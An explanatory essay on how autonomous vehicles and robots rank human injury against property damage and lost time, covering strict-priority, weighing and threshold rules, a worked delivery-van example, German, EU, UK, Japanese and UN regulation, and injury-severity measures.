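# Preventing human injury before material loss in the design of autonomous systems

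## Decisions that set human injury against material loss

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out its own actions without a person directing each one, such as a driverless car, delivery drone or warehouse robot. These machines move heavy objects near people, so the physically safest action for someone sometimes causes more material loss, meaning damaged property, lost money or lost time. One view is that preventing injury should then come first, however large the material loss. The rival view is that the machine should weigh material loss against injury at a set rate and add the two together.

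Someone has to choose between these views well before any accident. A human driver decides how to crash in the moment, but Goodall (2014) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that an automated vehicle follows logic a programmer wrote months or years earlier.

### How the machine chooses

Planning software generates candidate actions, predicts the possible outcomes of each and their probabilities, scores the actions, and carries out the best one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a working version for cars. At each time step, the planner samples many trajectories, or possible paths. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, as a spread of probabilities around the most likely path, and the planner uses this to calculate the chance of collision for each trajectory.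 A second model uses the masses, speeds, angle and area of impact to estimate how badly a collision would hurt a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner multiplies chance by harm to get a risk, rules out trajectories whose risk is too high, scores the rest and follows the best one.

The expected harm of an action is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which amounts to one expected death. This figure is only a way to compare unlikely disasters with likely mishaps, not a prediction that exactly one person will die.

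### The van example

Suppose a driverless van is carrying parcels along a city street when a cyclist falls in front of it. The software finds two candidate actions:

- Braking in lane carries a 2% chance of injuring the cyclist and damages nothing.
- Swerving into a row of parked cars carries a 0.1% chance of injuring the cyclist and does 30,000 euros of damage.

Nobody is in the van or the parked cars, and any injury would be equally serious however it happened. The expected number of injuries is therefore 0.02 for braking and 0.001 for swerving.

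The numbers in the van example are invented, but the scene is fairly ordinary. Two autonomous electric delivery vans began a year-long trial in Brussels on 30 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels becomes testing ground for self-driving delivery and rubbish vans* (2026). FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* describes, from Waymo's footage, how one of the company's driverless cars in Austin, Texas, swerved around a person who had fallen off a scooter into the road. The car hit nothing, so the safer course caused little material loss. The van example is harder because the space beside the van is full.

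*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) also offers some evidence that steering can work much better than braking. In 1,880 simulations of a car approaching a junction blocked by a truck, evasive steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases and cut the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. These results are simulated and involve a truck rather than a fallen cyclist, so they don't confirm the van's 2% and 0.1%. The study's classification of losses is more relevant here. It places vehicle damage three levels below death and two below injury, and it includes a last-resort manoeuvre, a controlled slide into an unavoidable crash, that can reduce the expected harm from injury to vehicle damage.

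### Three families of rule

**Strict priority** ranks options by injury first. Even a slight reduction in injury outweighs any saving in material cost, and cost decides only between options that are equal on injury. Philosophers call this lexical priority, and engineers call it lexicographic order. In 2017 a German government commission adopted a principle of this kind, putting human life before property damage, as *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes in a review of the field.

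*Formal Raising* (2026) gives a recent formal version. Its model counts how many required properties an action violates at each level of priority, then compares two actions at the highest level where their counts differ. The specification has no written exception permitting lies that protect life. It treats protection of life and truthfulness as separate properties with different ranks. A yes-or-no count is too coarse for the van, though. If the property forbade exposing a person to any risk, both options would violate it and the van would choose the cheaper one. If the options are ranked by the chance of injury, the van swerves because that reduces the chance from 2% to 0.1%, and it would do so even if the damage were 30 million euros.

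**Weighing** puts injury and material cost on one scale. Goodall's 2014 paper on crashes gives the general form, in which each trajectory $X$ receives a score

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

where $x$ runs over the possible outcomes, $s(x)$ is the severity of an outcome and $P(x \mid X)$ is its probability if the vehicle takes that trajectory. Property damage, injury and death all go into the same sum. Goodall regards the severity function as the morally difficult part, because it has to reduce these unlike things to comparable numbers.

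The choice depends on the exchange rate $r$, the material loss in euros that counts as equal to one injury. Braking scores $0.02r$, and swerving scores $0.001r + 30{,}000$. Swerving has the lower score only if $r$ exceeds about 1.58 million euros, which is the 30,000 euros of material loss divided by the 0.019 expected injuries that swerving avoids. The van therefore brakes at a rate of 1 million euros and swerves at 2 million.

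Whether a real rate would make the van brake or steer into the parked cars depends on how severe the cyclist's injury would be. Goodall cites a US Department of Transportation figure of $9.4 million for preventing one death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. If the injury were fatal, that rate would be well above the level needed to send the van into the parked cars. A rate suited to a broken wrist might well make it brake.

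Companies have at least considered weighing human injury against other outcomes. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a series of patents from Google and later Waymo that score each action by multiplying the magnitude of each risk by its probability and adding up the resulting penalties. Goodall's 2016 paper reproduces a table from one of these patents, for a car that is stuck behind a truck at a traffic light and might move left to see better. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing what a camera can see from the present position has the same penalty, with a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%. Interference with a planned right turn has a penalty of 50, more than seven times that of the table's four collision risks combined. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples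 and may not reflect any deployed system. Even so, the table shows that a car's choices can depend heavily on numbers that few people outside the company would ever see.

The third approach is **an acceptable-risk threshold**. The designers set a level of injury risk, and the system treats all options below it as equally safe and chooses the one that costs least. With a threshold of 3%, both of the van's options pass, and it brakes because braking costs nothing. With a threshold of 1%, only swerving passes. With a threshold of 0.05%, neither passes, and the designers need a fallback. If the fallback is to take the least risky option available, the van swerves, and the system is applying strict priority again.

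The Munich planner described earlier has a similar threshold and fallback. Geisslinger and colleagues apply the threshold to risk, which they define as probability times harm, and leave the threshold's value for society to settle. They note that speed limits and rules on safe distances already imply such a limit. Below the threshold, the planner still counts risk, adding it to terms for comfort and for reaching the destination quickly. The researchers exclude property damage because personal injury "must be clearly prioritized in any case". But the planner does weigh risk against lost time, which is also a material loss.

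The three approaches differ most when the gap in risk between options is small. In a variant of the van example, the chance of injury is 0.1% for swerving and 0.1% plus one in a billion for braking, and swerving still does 30,000 euros of damage. The price per injury avoided is 30,000 divided by a billionth, or 30 trillion euros. Under strict priority, the van still swerves. Under weighing, it brakes at any exchange rate below 30 trillion, and under a 1% threshold it brakes because both risks are below the threshold. No fixed exchange rate can match strict priority in every case, because a small enough gap in risk will always push the price above that rate. The main difficulty that probability creates for strict priority is whether a ranking should respond to a difference of one in a billion at all.

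### Injury against cost, and person against person

Public discussion of driverless cars has focused on a different problem, the trolley case, in which a vehicle must choose which people to harm. The name comes from a thought experiment about a runaway tram. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) describes these cases as having two available actions, known consequences, and at least two affected parties whose interests cannot all be met. In a standard example, a car must either kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

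In the van example, only the cyclist could be hurt. The owners of the parked cars could lose money, which matters to them, but they are not at risk of injury. Someone can therefore hold that preventing injury always comes before protecting property without having an opinion about the five pedestrians and the passenger. But if a driver were sitting in one of the parked cars, the van example would become the same kind of problem. Swerving would move risk from the cyclist to the driver, and ranking people above property would not help choose between them.

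Part of Keeling's argument does apply to choices between injury and cost. He separates the probabilities in a risky decision from the value that a designer assigns to each outcome, and argues that working with probabilities does not settle what those values should be. Even if perfect sensors measured the chances as exactly 2% and 0.1%, the van's designers would still have to decide how much weight to give 30,000 euros against that difference.

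### Emergencies, everyday driving and design budgets

The fallen cyclist is an emergency, with a person already in danger and about a second to act. Most driving is less urgent, but according to Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, travel at a reasonable speed involves some risk even with perfect sensing and hardware that never fails. The vehicle must therefore keep deciding how much risk to accept and how to distribute it, for example when it chooses how much room to leave a pedestrian or how closely to follow the car ahead. Each decision looks trivial on its own, but software repeats it across a whole fleet, and Krügel and Uhl remark that when a situation occurs a million times, some collisions are unavoidable.

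Giving strict priority to preventing injury has different effects in emergencies and in everyday traffic. In an emergency, it occasionally means damaging a row of parked cars. In everyday traffic, a van is nearly always a little safer at 29 km/h than at 30, and safer again at 28, so if saving time can never count against injury, the van must keep slowing until it stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, is an early popular form of the priority. It forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm, and it outranks both obedience and the robot's own survival. Goodall reads the laws as a literary device for exposing the flaws of such rules, and notes that a car that followed the First Law literally might not leave its driveway.

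Experts seem to want a looser priority for safety in routine driving. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), a study of expert judgements, found that experts often cited efficiency and comfort, but usually alongside safety, which makes them secondary. Which reason dominated also depended on the situation. These judgements give safety a kind of priority, but hardly one so strict that a one-in-a-billion risk outweighs any amount of lost time.

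A designer can use different rules for routine operation and emergencies. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues weighs risk together with comfort and travel time while an acceptable trajectory exists. Once none exists, it considers only risk until the danger has passed.

Design budgets are a third setting. A van's maker decides how much to spend on brakes, sensors and testing, and almost any further spending would reduce injuries by some amount. Under strict priority, the maker would keep spending until it had no money left for anything else. In practice, managers compare the expected harm that an improvement prevents with its price, which requires an exchange rate between injury and money, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose better brakes cost 200 euros a van and would prevent one injury over the life of a 10,000-van fleet. That is 2 million euros per injury avoided. A maker that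 declines the brakes but programs strict priority for emergencies is inconsistent, because it refuses to pay 2 million euros per injury avoided during design but would pay 30 trillion on the road.

There is a case for treating the two differently, although doing so looks inconsistent. Figures such as the 9.4 million dollars are meant for ranking safety improvements that will spare people no one can identify in advance, and Goodall notes that most people do not consult them when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. The cyclist's case is closer to the miners' than to a budget decision, though a 2% chance of injury makes the resemblance weaker. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, which would keep emergencies and budgets on one scale while valuing a life very differently in each.

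## Laws and guidelines that rank people above property

German law gives human life the highest priority when a driverless vehicle cannot avoid doing harm. This ranking goes back to an ethics commission that began work for the federal transport ministry (BMVI) in September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, whose fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 it issued twenty rules in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The rules had no legal force, but parliament wrote some of them into the Road Traffic Act in 2021.

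### The German Ethics Commission's rules

Rule 2 begins with what reads like a strict priority: "The protection of individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations." Elsewhere the commission counts mobility and saved time among the utilitarian advantages of automated driving, so the rule seems to put people above lost time as well as damaged property. But under the same rule, automated vehicles need only do less harm than human drivers to be licensed. Rule 3 adds that technically unavoidable residual risks are no obstacle if the overall balance of risks is positive.

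That condition is much easier to meet than strict priority. Suppose human drivers injure ten people a year while delivering a city's parcels, and driverless vans would injure four. Rules 2 and 3 allow the vans. Applying strict priority to every decision would also mean comparing the vans with no road delivery at all, without counting the convenience of home delivery in their favour. The commission evidently did not want to go that far. In a passage on whether the state may stop people from driving themselves, it writes, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom."

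Rule 7 applies directly to the van example. It gives human life top priority among legally protected interests when a hazard is unavoidable despite every technical precaution. Designers must program the vehicle, as far as technology allows, "to accept damage to animals or property in a conflict" if this can prevent personal injury. The rule sets no limit on the damage, so if swerving would spare the cyclist, the van should hit the parked cars regardless of the repair cost.

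But Rule 7 applies only once a hazard has become unavoidable, so it doesn't determine how fast the van should have been going before the cyclist fell. Rule 5 covers that stage and calls for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Rule 7 also mentions only animals and property, not lost time. And it covers preventing an injury, whereas swerving in the van example only makes one less likely.

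The two sentences of rule 7 also differ in scope. The first gives priority to "human life" and the second to preventing "personal injury". The word "thus" presents the second as a consequence of the first, but it doesn't follow, since an injury such as a broken wrist doesn't threaten life. The commission's commentary supports the wider reading, which covers all personal injury. It prefers property damage to personal injury in every case where the consequences can be assessed, and describes a possible program that would choose property damage over injury, injury over death, and then the lowest number of victims. Once injury to people is ruled out, the commentary puts protecting highly developed animals ahead of avoiding simple, calculable property damage.

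The commission had doubts about its own rule. Hitting property could cause a road tanker to spill oil or a big city's power grid to collapse, and either might hurt people. The commission concluded that nobody can consistently minimise personal injury without also estimating the injuries that property damage leads to. It adopted the simple rule anyway, because no vehicle could make such estimates at the time, and because the rule was feasible and promised the largest reduction in accidents in most cases. This is a sensible engineering argument for a rule of thumb, but the commentary's claim that human life has "unconditional priority" needs a different kind of argument.

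Rules 8 and 9 cover choices between people, where the commission was far less willing to set a ranking. Under rule 8, designers cannot standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

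The commission reconciles those last two parts of rule 9, which look contradictory, by asking whether the victims can be identified yet. Before an accident, a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, as a vaccination programme is even though it will harm a few people. Once particular people are in view, BMVI rules out sacrificing one to save several. The members could not agree on what should happen when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save, so they recommended further study.

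### The German act and decree

Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act lists what the equipment of a driverless vehicle must be able to do. In the wording of the government's bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design aims at avoiding and reducing harm.
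- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system takes account of how important each interest is, and the protection of human life has the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system gives no weight to personal characteristics.

As of 28 May 2026, German law still gave priority to life and banned weighting people by their characteristics, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

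The act keeps the first sentence of rule 7 but drops the second, so its wording gives top rank only to life and doesn't require a vehicle to accept property damage in order to prevent an injury. If the fallen cyclist might die, the van should swerve. If the worst likely outcome is a broken wrist, the act requires only that the system take account of the importance of each interest, and a designer could arguably do that by setting an exchange rate between injury and property damage. A court might well read the act more broadly, because the government's explanatory memorandum cites rule 7 as the act's model and invokes the constitutional right to bodily integrity as well as the right to life.

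The ranking also applies only when harm to one interest or another is unavoidable. The van has a 98% chance of braking without hurting anyone or damaging anything, so it's doubtful whether the ranking applies here. The general duty to avoid and reduce harm does apply, but it contains no ranking.

Two other, more concrete requirements in section 1e deal with lost time. If a vehicle could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", which means stopping in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on. A remote human supervisor can propose a different manoeuvre, but if it would endanger anyone, the vehicle must enter the minimal-risk condition instead of carrying out the manoeuvre. The bill contains no exception for urgent deliveries or very small dangers.

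The detailed requirements are in a June 2022 decree, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament last amended in May 2026. It requires a vehicle to detect people, animals and objects around it, predict how they will move, and weigh the risks to all the interests affected. The vehicle must then carry out a manoeuvre that fits both the result of that weighing and the act's ranking, which puts human life at the top.

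The decree's rule for emergencies comes closer than the act to settling the van example. A vehicle must avoid colliding with a person if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers no other road user, bystander or occupant. The decree does not list property damage as a reason not to swerve. The van should therefore steer into empty parked cars if that is the only way to miss the cyclist. If the swerve would endanger a driver sitting in one of those cars, the duty to swerve would no longer apply.

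The decree also limits how far a manufacturer may favour its own passengers. When a vehicle can avert a danger to its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not rank the protection of those people below that of the occupants. The commission had declined to make self-protection subordinate in general, although its rule 9 forbids people who take part in creating traffic risks from sacrificing those who don't. The decree also protects other road users, including drivers who create risks themselves, and leaves designers free to treat everyone equally.

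In ordinary driving, the decree combines a sweeping priority with several thresholds. Its first annex requires the vehicle to give "highest priority" to the safety of all road users, bystanders and occupants. This covers a broken wrist as well as a death, and it applies to the whole driving task. Read literally, it would bring back the van that keeps slowing down until it stops. But other provisions clearly assume that some risk is acceptable:

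- An authority may approve an operating area if the vehicles do not significantly endanger life and limb beyond the general risk from normal local traffic. They must not impair the smooth flow of traffic either.
- When a vehicle has to give way, it must keep a calculated time to impact of more than three seconds from the road user with priority. A manufacturer may depart from this figure if it documents a sufficient justification.
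- Where a safety analysis identifies a hazard, the manufacturer must prevent it or reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The first of these is effectively an acceptable-risk threshold, with its level set by local human drivers. In bad weather, though, a vehicle is expected under the decree to slow down as much as necessary to meet the requirements, even if it has to stop.

Checking whether a vehicle follows the ranking is a separate problem. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal vehicle authority, that its vehicle meets section 1e. In the memorandum to the bill, the federal government accepted that for a transitional period this declaration would have to suffice wherever the authority could not yet test a technical requirement. The decree has since strengthened the authority's power by requiring manufacturers to provide access to software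 and algorithms on request, so an official could look for something like the penalty table in Google's patent. Operators must also store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves.

### The gap in the German act

Critics object that the act leaves choices between people largely unregulated. It forbids weighting people by personal characteristics, and the decree forbids putting occupants first, but section 1e has no rule about the number of people at risk. If a van must hit either one pedestrian or two, the act does not specify which. The manufacturer must still program a response, even if it is only to brake in lane.

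In the memorandum to the bill, the German government replies that detailed rules for individual dilemmas are unworkable because no advance assessment of such cases could be complete. It considers a general rule more suitable as a framework for programming, and says any such rule must respect the constitution's guarantees of human dignity, life and bodily integrity.

This is a good reason not to write a catalogue of accidents, but a weaker one for leaving out the number of people hurt, since "injure as few people as possible" is itself a general rule and the commission had called programming of roughly that kind possibly justifiable. Constitutional caution was probably a bigger reason. In its 2006 ruling on the Aviation Security Act, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The commission followed that judgment and had failed to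 agree on the hardest cases. Parliament may have had little to gain from deciding them in a traffic law.

The gap barely weakens the ranking of life above property, which doesn't depend on how many people are on each side. It matters more when a vehicle cannot determine which kind of choice it faces, for instance because its sensors cannot detect whether anyone is sitting in a parked car.

### Rules that set a level of safety

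German approval of a driverless vehicle is valid only in Germany. For the European Union as a whole, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated driving systems. As adopted in 2022, it requires a vehicle in an emergency to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. It shares two of the German provisions on choices between people: the vehicle must not weight people by personal characteristics or subordinate lives outside it to lives inside. But it has no counterpart to rule 7 on damage to property. It suggests an indicative threshold for residual risk of one death per ten million hours of operation.

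The EU regulation covers automated parking, as well as passenger and goods vehicles within a defined area or on a fixed route between two points, so a delivery van could qualify. In late May 2026 manufacturers could still use it only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quote a 2022 answer in which the European Commission promised to develop the rules for larger series by July 2024. They also report that no manufacturer had yet introduced vehicles of this kind in Germany in significant numbers. The German ranking and the EU threshold have therefore had little practical use on German roads so far.

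Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a level of safety without ranking people above property. A vehicle passes the act's self-driving test only if it can travel to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers must also write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve overall road safety in Great Britain. The full system is not yet complete, and in 2025 the government scheduled it for the second half of 2027. The act does not specify how much a manufacturer should spend to make a vehicle safer still. Under British workplace safety law, the test for such spending is whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

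Japan's transport ministry issued safety guidelines in 2018 for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 of the international automation scale. Level 4 vehicles drive themselves under defined conditions without needing a person to take over. The guidelines require that an automated system, when operating within its defined conditions, not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable accident that injures or kills someone. This definition of safety excludes accidents that damage only property, and the guidelines don't specify how much property a vehicle should damage to prevent an injury or death. Japanese law has allowed Level 4 services on public roads since April 2023.

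The newest rules come from the United Nations, where a working party adopted a draft in January 2026. Its central principle, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), is that a system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Under the drafts, manufacturers must supply much of the proof. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety management system, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once it is on the road.

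UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle-standards forum had approved the framework, which would probably enter into force in about a month. That estimate was too early for the binding approval rules, draft Regulation No. 185. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. The regulation will be adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. As of early December 2026 it is not in force, and it cannot be before the end of January 2027.

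A standard such as freedom from unreasonable risk usually applies to a vehicle's performance across many journeys, whereas a ranking applies to each choice. A fleet of vans could be safer overall than careful human drivers and still brake in the van example because its designers had set a low exchange rate. A fleet that put the cyclist first every time could still fail the safety standard if its sensors often missed people. Whether a risk is unreasonable also commonly depends in part on what it would take to remove it, so the standard allows cost to be considered.

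## What counts as an injury and what counts as a material cost

A rule that puts injury before material cost has to distinguish the two, and engineering standards do this differently. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares several. In ISO 26262, a standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, harm means physical injury or damage to people, so a van that wrecks parked cars without hurting anyone has done no harm. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, counts any "loss", including property damage, injury to animals and human death. Koopman and Widen's own definition adds damage to the machine and wider losses to society. The broader definitions cover more problems but don't establish which losses should take priority.

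### Grading injuries

A bodily injury is physical damage to a living person. The usual way to grade one is the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) maintains. It grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), based partly on the threat to life. A shallow cut is a 1, a fractured breastbone a 2, an open fracture of the upper arm a 3 and a ruptured liver a 5. For someone with several injuries, crash researchers commonly use the highest grade, called the MAIS, so "MAIS3+" means at least one injury of grade 3 (serious) or higher. AAAM's *General AIS FAQs* explains that grade 6 is not a code for death. People can also die of injuries with lower grades, so researchers often record death separately.

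AAAM's *About AIS* describes the scale as ordinal. A grade 4 injury is worse than a grade 3, but the grades don't show how much worse, and two grade 2 injuries don't add up to a grade 4. Designers can use the grades as they are for a strict priority rule, which needs only an order. To weigh harms against each other, they need a number for each grade, which they have to find elsewhere.

ISO 26262 has a coarser scale for injuries. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists its classes as light and moderate injuries (S1), severe injuries that the victim will probably survive (S2), and injuries where survival is uncertain (S3).

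Grading injuries by severity fixes a fault in a rule that separates only injury from property damage. A vehicle that simply counted injuries would let one person die to spare two others a bruise. A strict ranking of death, serious injury, minor injury and property damage avoids that, but it puts one death ahead of any number of serious injuries, so a vehicle following it would leave fifty people paralysed to save one life.

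### From impact speed to injury

A planner can predict how fast the vehicle will hit someone, and an injury-risk curve turns that speed into the probability of an injury of at least a given grade. To draw one, researchers reconstruct the impact speeds of real crashes, look up the victims' injuries and fit an S-shaped curve. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so they weighted each crash to match national figures. For a pedestrian and a vehicle with the sample's average characteristics, the probability of serious injury or death is

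$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.460 - 0.091(v - 42.79)}}$$

where $v$ is the impact speed in km/h. The probability is about 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. A separate curve for death reaches 50% at 68 km/h.

Road-safety researchers often treat the 10% point on a risk curve as the limit of a safe impact speed. Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) explains that nobody can accurately identify a speed with zero risk, and accepts that some deaths will still occur at this level. The limit also depends on which crashes the curve is based on. *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, by Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues, used German data and put the limit at 34 km/h for pedestrians. An impact at 30 km/h would pass a 10% threshold on the German curve but fail it on the American one, which gives a risk of 16%. Monfort and Mueller think taller American vehicles probably explain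 most of the gap between the two countries.

Grading injuries by severity also changes the van example, which has so far treated them all as equally serious. An appendix to *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) gives a model of cyclist injuries fitted to German crashes. Its coefficients imply that a cyclist hurt by a car at 20 km/h has a 23% chance of more than a minor injury and a 0.2% chance of dying. At 50 km/h, the chances are 59% and 2.5%. If braking has a 2% chance of injuring the fallen cyclist, the chance of killing the cyclist is about one in 29,000 at 20 km/h and one in 2,000 at 50 km/h.

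### Cases at the border

Suppose a warehouse robot is carrying an overheating battery and can reach the exit only by pushing past a worker, who will probably get a bruised leg. If it waits, everyone will leave safely, but the building will burn down. A bruise is an injury, so under a strict two-class rule the robot waits. Grading injuries by severity doesn't change this, because even a minor injury still ranks above property. The robot moves only if its designers allow property damage to be weighed against minor injuries, and they must then define which injuries are minor. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) is an imperfect guide, since an injury that poses little threat to life could still end a pianist's career.

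Grading injuries by severity is more useful when both options could injure someone. Goodall points out that a literal ban on harming people would prohibit sudden braking, because it could give the passengers whiplash. A graded rule permits the braking if it prevents something worse.

Damage to property can also injure people later. A gas main, a power line and a crate of blood for a hospital are all property, so under a two-class rule that covers only the immediate collision, a vehicle would sacrifice any of them to spare someone a bruise. The German commission worried about power grids for this reason, and Koopman and Widen report an incident in which a robotaxi dragged downed power lines along a street. If the rule includes later injuries, grades of injury allow the vehicle to compare a possible death at the hospital with a broken wrist now. But almost any damage has some remote chance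 of killing someone, if only through lost income, and under a strict ranking even a remote chance of death comes first. Designers therefore need to limit which consequences the vehicle considers. They could decide in advance to count the loss of gas mains, substations and medical cargo as injury, and treat other objects as property. That would miss some dangers, but a vehicle could apply it.

Lost time is normally a material cost, but a patient in an ambulance can die because a road is blocked. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen, although nobody had definitively traced an injury to one. A vehicle that stops because it cannot handle a situation may be following a two-class rule, since a stationary vehicle is unlikely to hit anyone. A graded rule should compare the risk of moving with the risk to the patient,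 but the vehicle has no information about how ill the patient is, or whether there is one. Koopman and Widen suggest a fixed constraint instead. When a fire truck is nearby with its lights and siren on, the vehicle must leave the traffic lane regardless of its software's collision estimates. This seems the better approach because it doesn't require guessing a patient's condition.

Psychological harm fits neither class. Suppose the van stops a few centimetres from the cyclist, who is physically unhurt but sleeps badly for months. ISO 26262 counts only physical harm, and AIS classifies damage to the body. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) discusses physical safety separately, in terms of severity and likelihood. Trauma isn't property damage either, so a two-class rule gives it no weight, even as a tie-breaker between two manoeuvres.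 A graded rule could include it, but would need several grades for it. With only one, a bruise would outweigh months of distress if trauma ranked below minor injury, and a brief fright would outweigh a bruise if it ranked above. Psychological harm would also need its own method of prediction, because impact speed can't be used to predict harm when there is no collision.

Animals are easier to classify, though not everyone will accept the result. In *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, Yu and Lu (2024) imagine an accident involving a driver and a pet dog. They write that the law protects the driver first, partly because it defines pets as property. Under a rule with only two classes, human injury and property damage, the dog would be weighed against other property by its market value, and a stray might count for nothing. A graded rule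 can rank animals between minor human injury and property, much as the German commission did for highly developed animals. If that ranking is strict, a vehicle should wreck any number of empty cars to save one dog, and someone has to decide whether the rule also covers animals such as pigeons.

Yu and Lu then replace the human driver with an automated driving system. The system is neither a citizen nor a living thing, so the old reason for protecting the driver no longer applies. Both kinds of rule can treat the machine's own hardware as property, and a graded rule might rank it below other people's belongings. But some hardware protects people. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian, lost track of the person and then dragged them while pulling over. A manoeuvre that breaks a van's sensors could make such a mistake more likely, so the price of the sensors understates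 the harm of breaking them.

### Measures of harm

Designers also have to choose what the planner minimises. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 60 km/h, another has a 30% chance of hitting one at 30 km/h, and anyone hit is at least slightly hurt. The injury probabilities below come from Monfort and Mueller's formulas, again for average characteristics.

| Measure | 10% chance at 60 km/h | 30% chance at 30 km/h | Manoeuvre chosen |
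|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number injured | 0.10 | 0.30 | 60 km/h |
| Moderate injury or worse | 8.9% | 12.2% | 60 km/h |
| Serious injury or worse | 7.5% | 4.9% | 30 km/h |
| Death | 2.4% | 0.2% | 30 km/h |
| Squared speed times probability | 360 | 270 | 30 km/h |

A planner that minimises the number of people injured chooses an action with about ten times the risk of death. Even when only injury curves are used, the decision changes if the designer moves the cut-off from moderate to serious injury.

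Squared speed can be calculated without medical data. A vehicle's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared, so for one van squared speed and total energy give the same ranking. Energy is also central to Vision Zero, the road-safety policy that aims to end deaths and serious injuries. Rizzi, Boström and colleagues say it aspires to keep kinetic energy below what people can tolerate. But the human body absorbs only part of the energy in a crash, as the European Commission notes, and a car's structure can absorb much of the rest.

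A planner that minimizes squared speed can hit the person at greater risk of serious injury. Suppose the van must hit either a pedestrian at 35 km/h or an oncoming car at a closing speed of 90 km/h, and that the van behaves like a passenger car in the crash. Squared speed is 6.6 times higher for the car, so the planner would hit the pedestrian. Campolettano and colleagues put the 10% risk of serious injury at 34 km/h for pedestrians and 99 km/h for frontal car crashes, so the risk would be above 10% for the pedestrian and below 10% for someone in the car.

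The energy that reaches a person would be a better measure, but a planner can only estimate it from a model of the crash. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler substitute, which multiplies the change in a road user's speed by a vulnerability constant. The constant puts different road users, such as pedestrians and people in cars, on a common scale based on the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. The formula assumes that doubling the change in speed doubles the harm, whereas on Monfort and Mueller's curve an increase from 15 to 30 km/h more than triples the risk of serious injury.

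*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) uses vehicle damage as a sign of injury. In its simulation, a car chooses between hitting pedestrians and hitting a rigid barrier. The car scores the risk to pedestrians by impact speed and the risk to its occupants by how far its front would crumple, with more than 59 centimetres indicating a high risk. The same crumpling in an empty van causes only repair costs, so the measure works only if the system has a count of the people on board.

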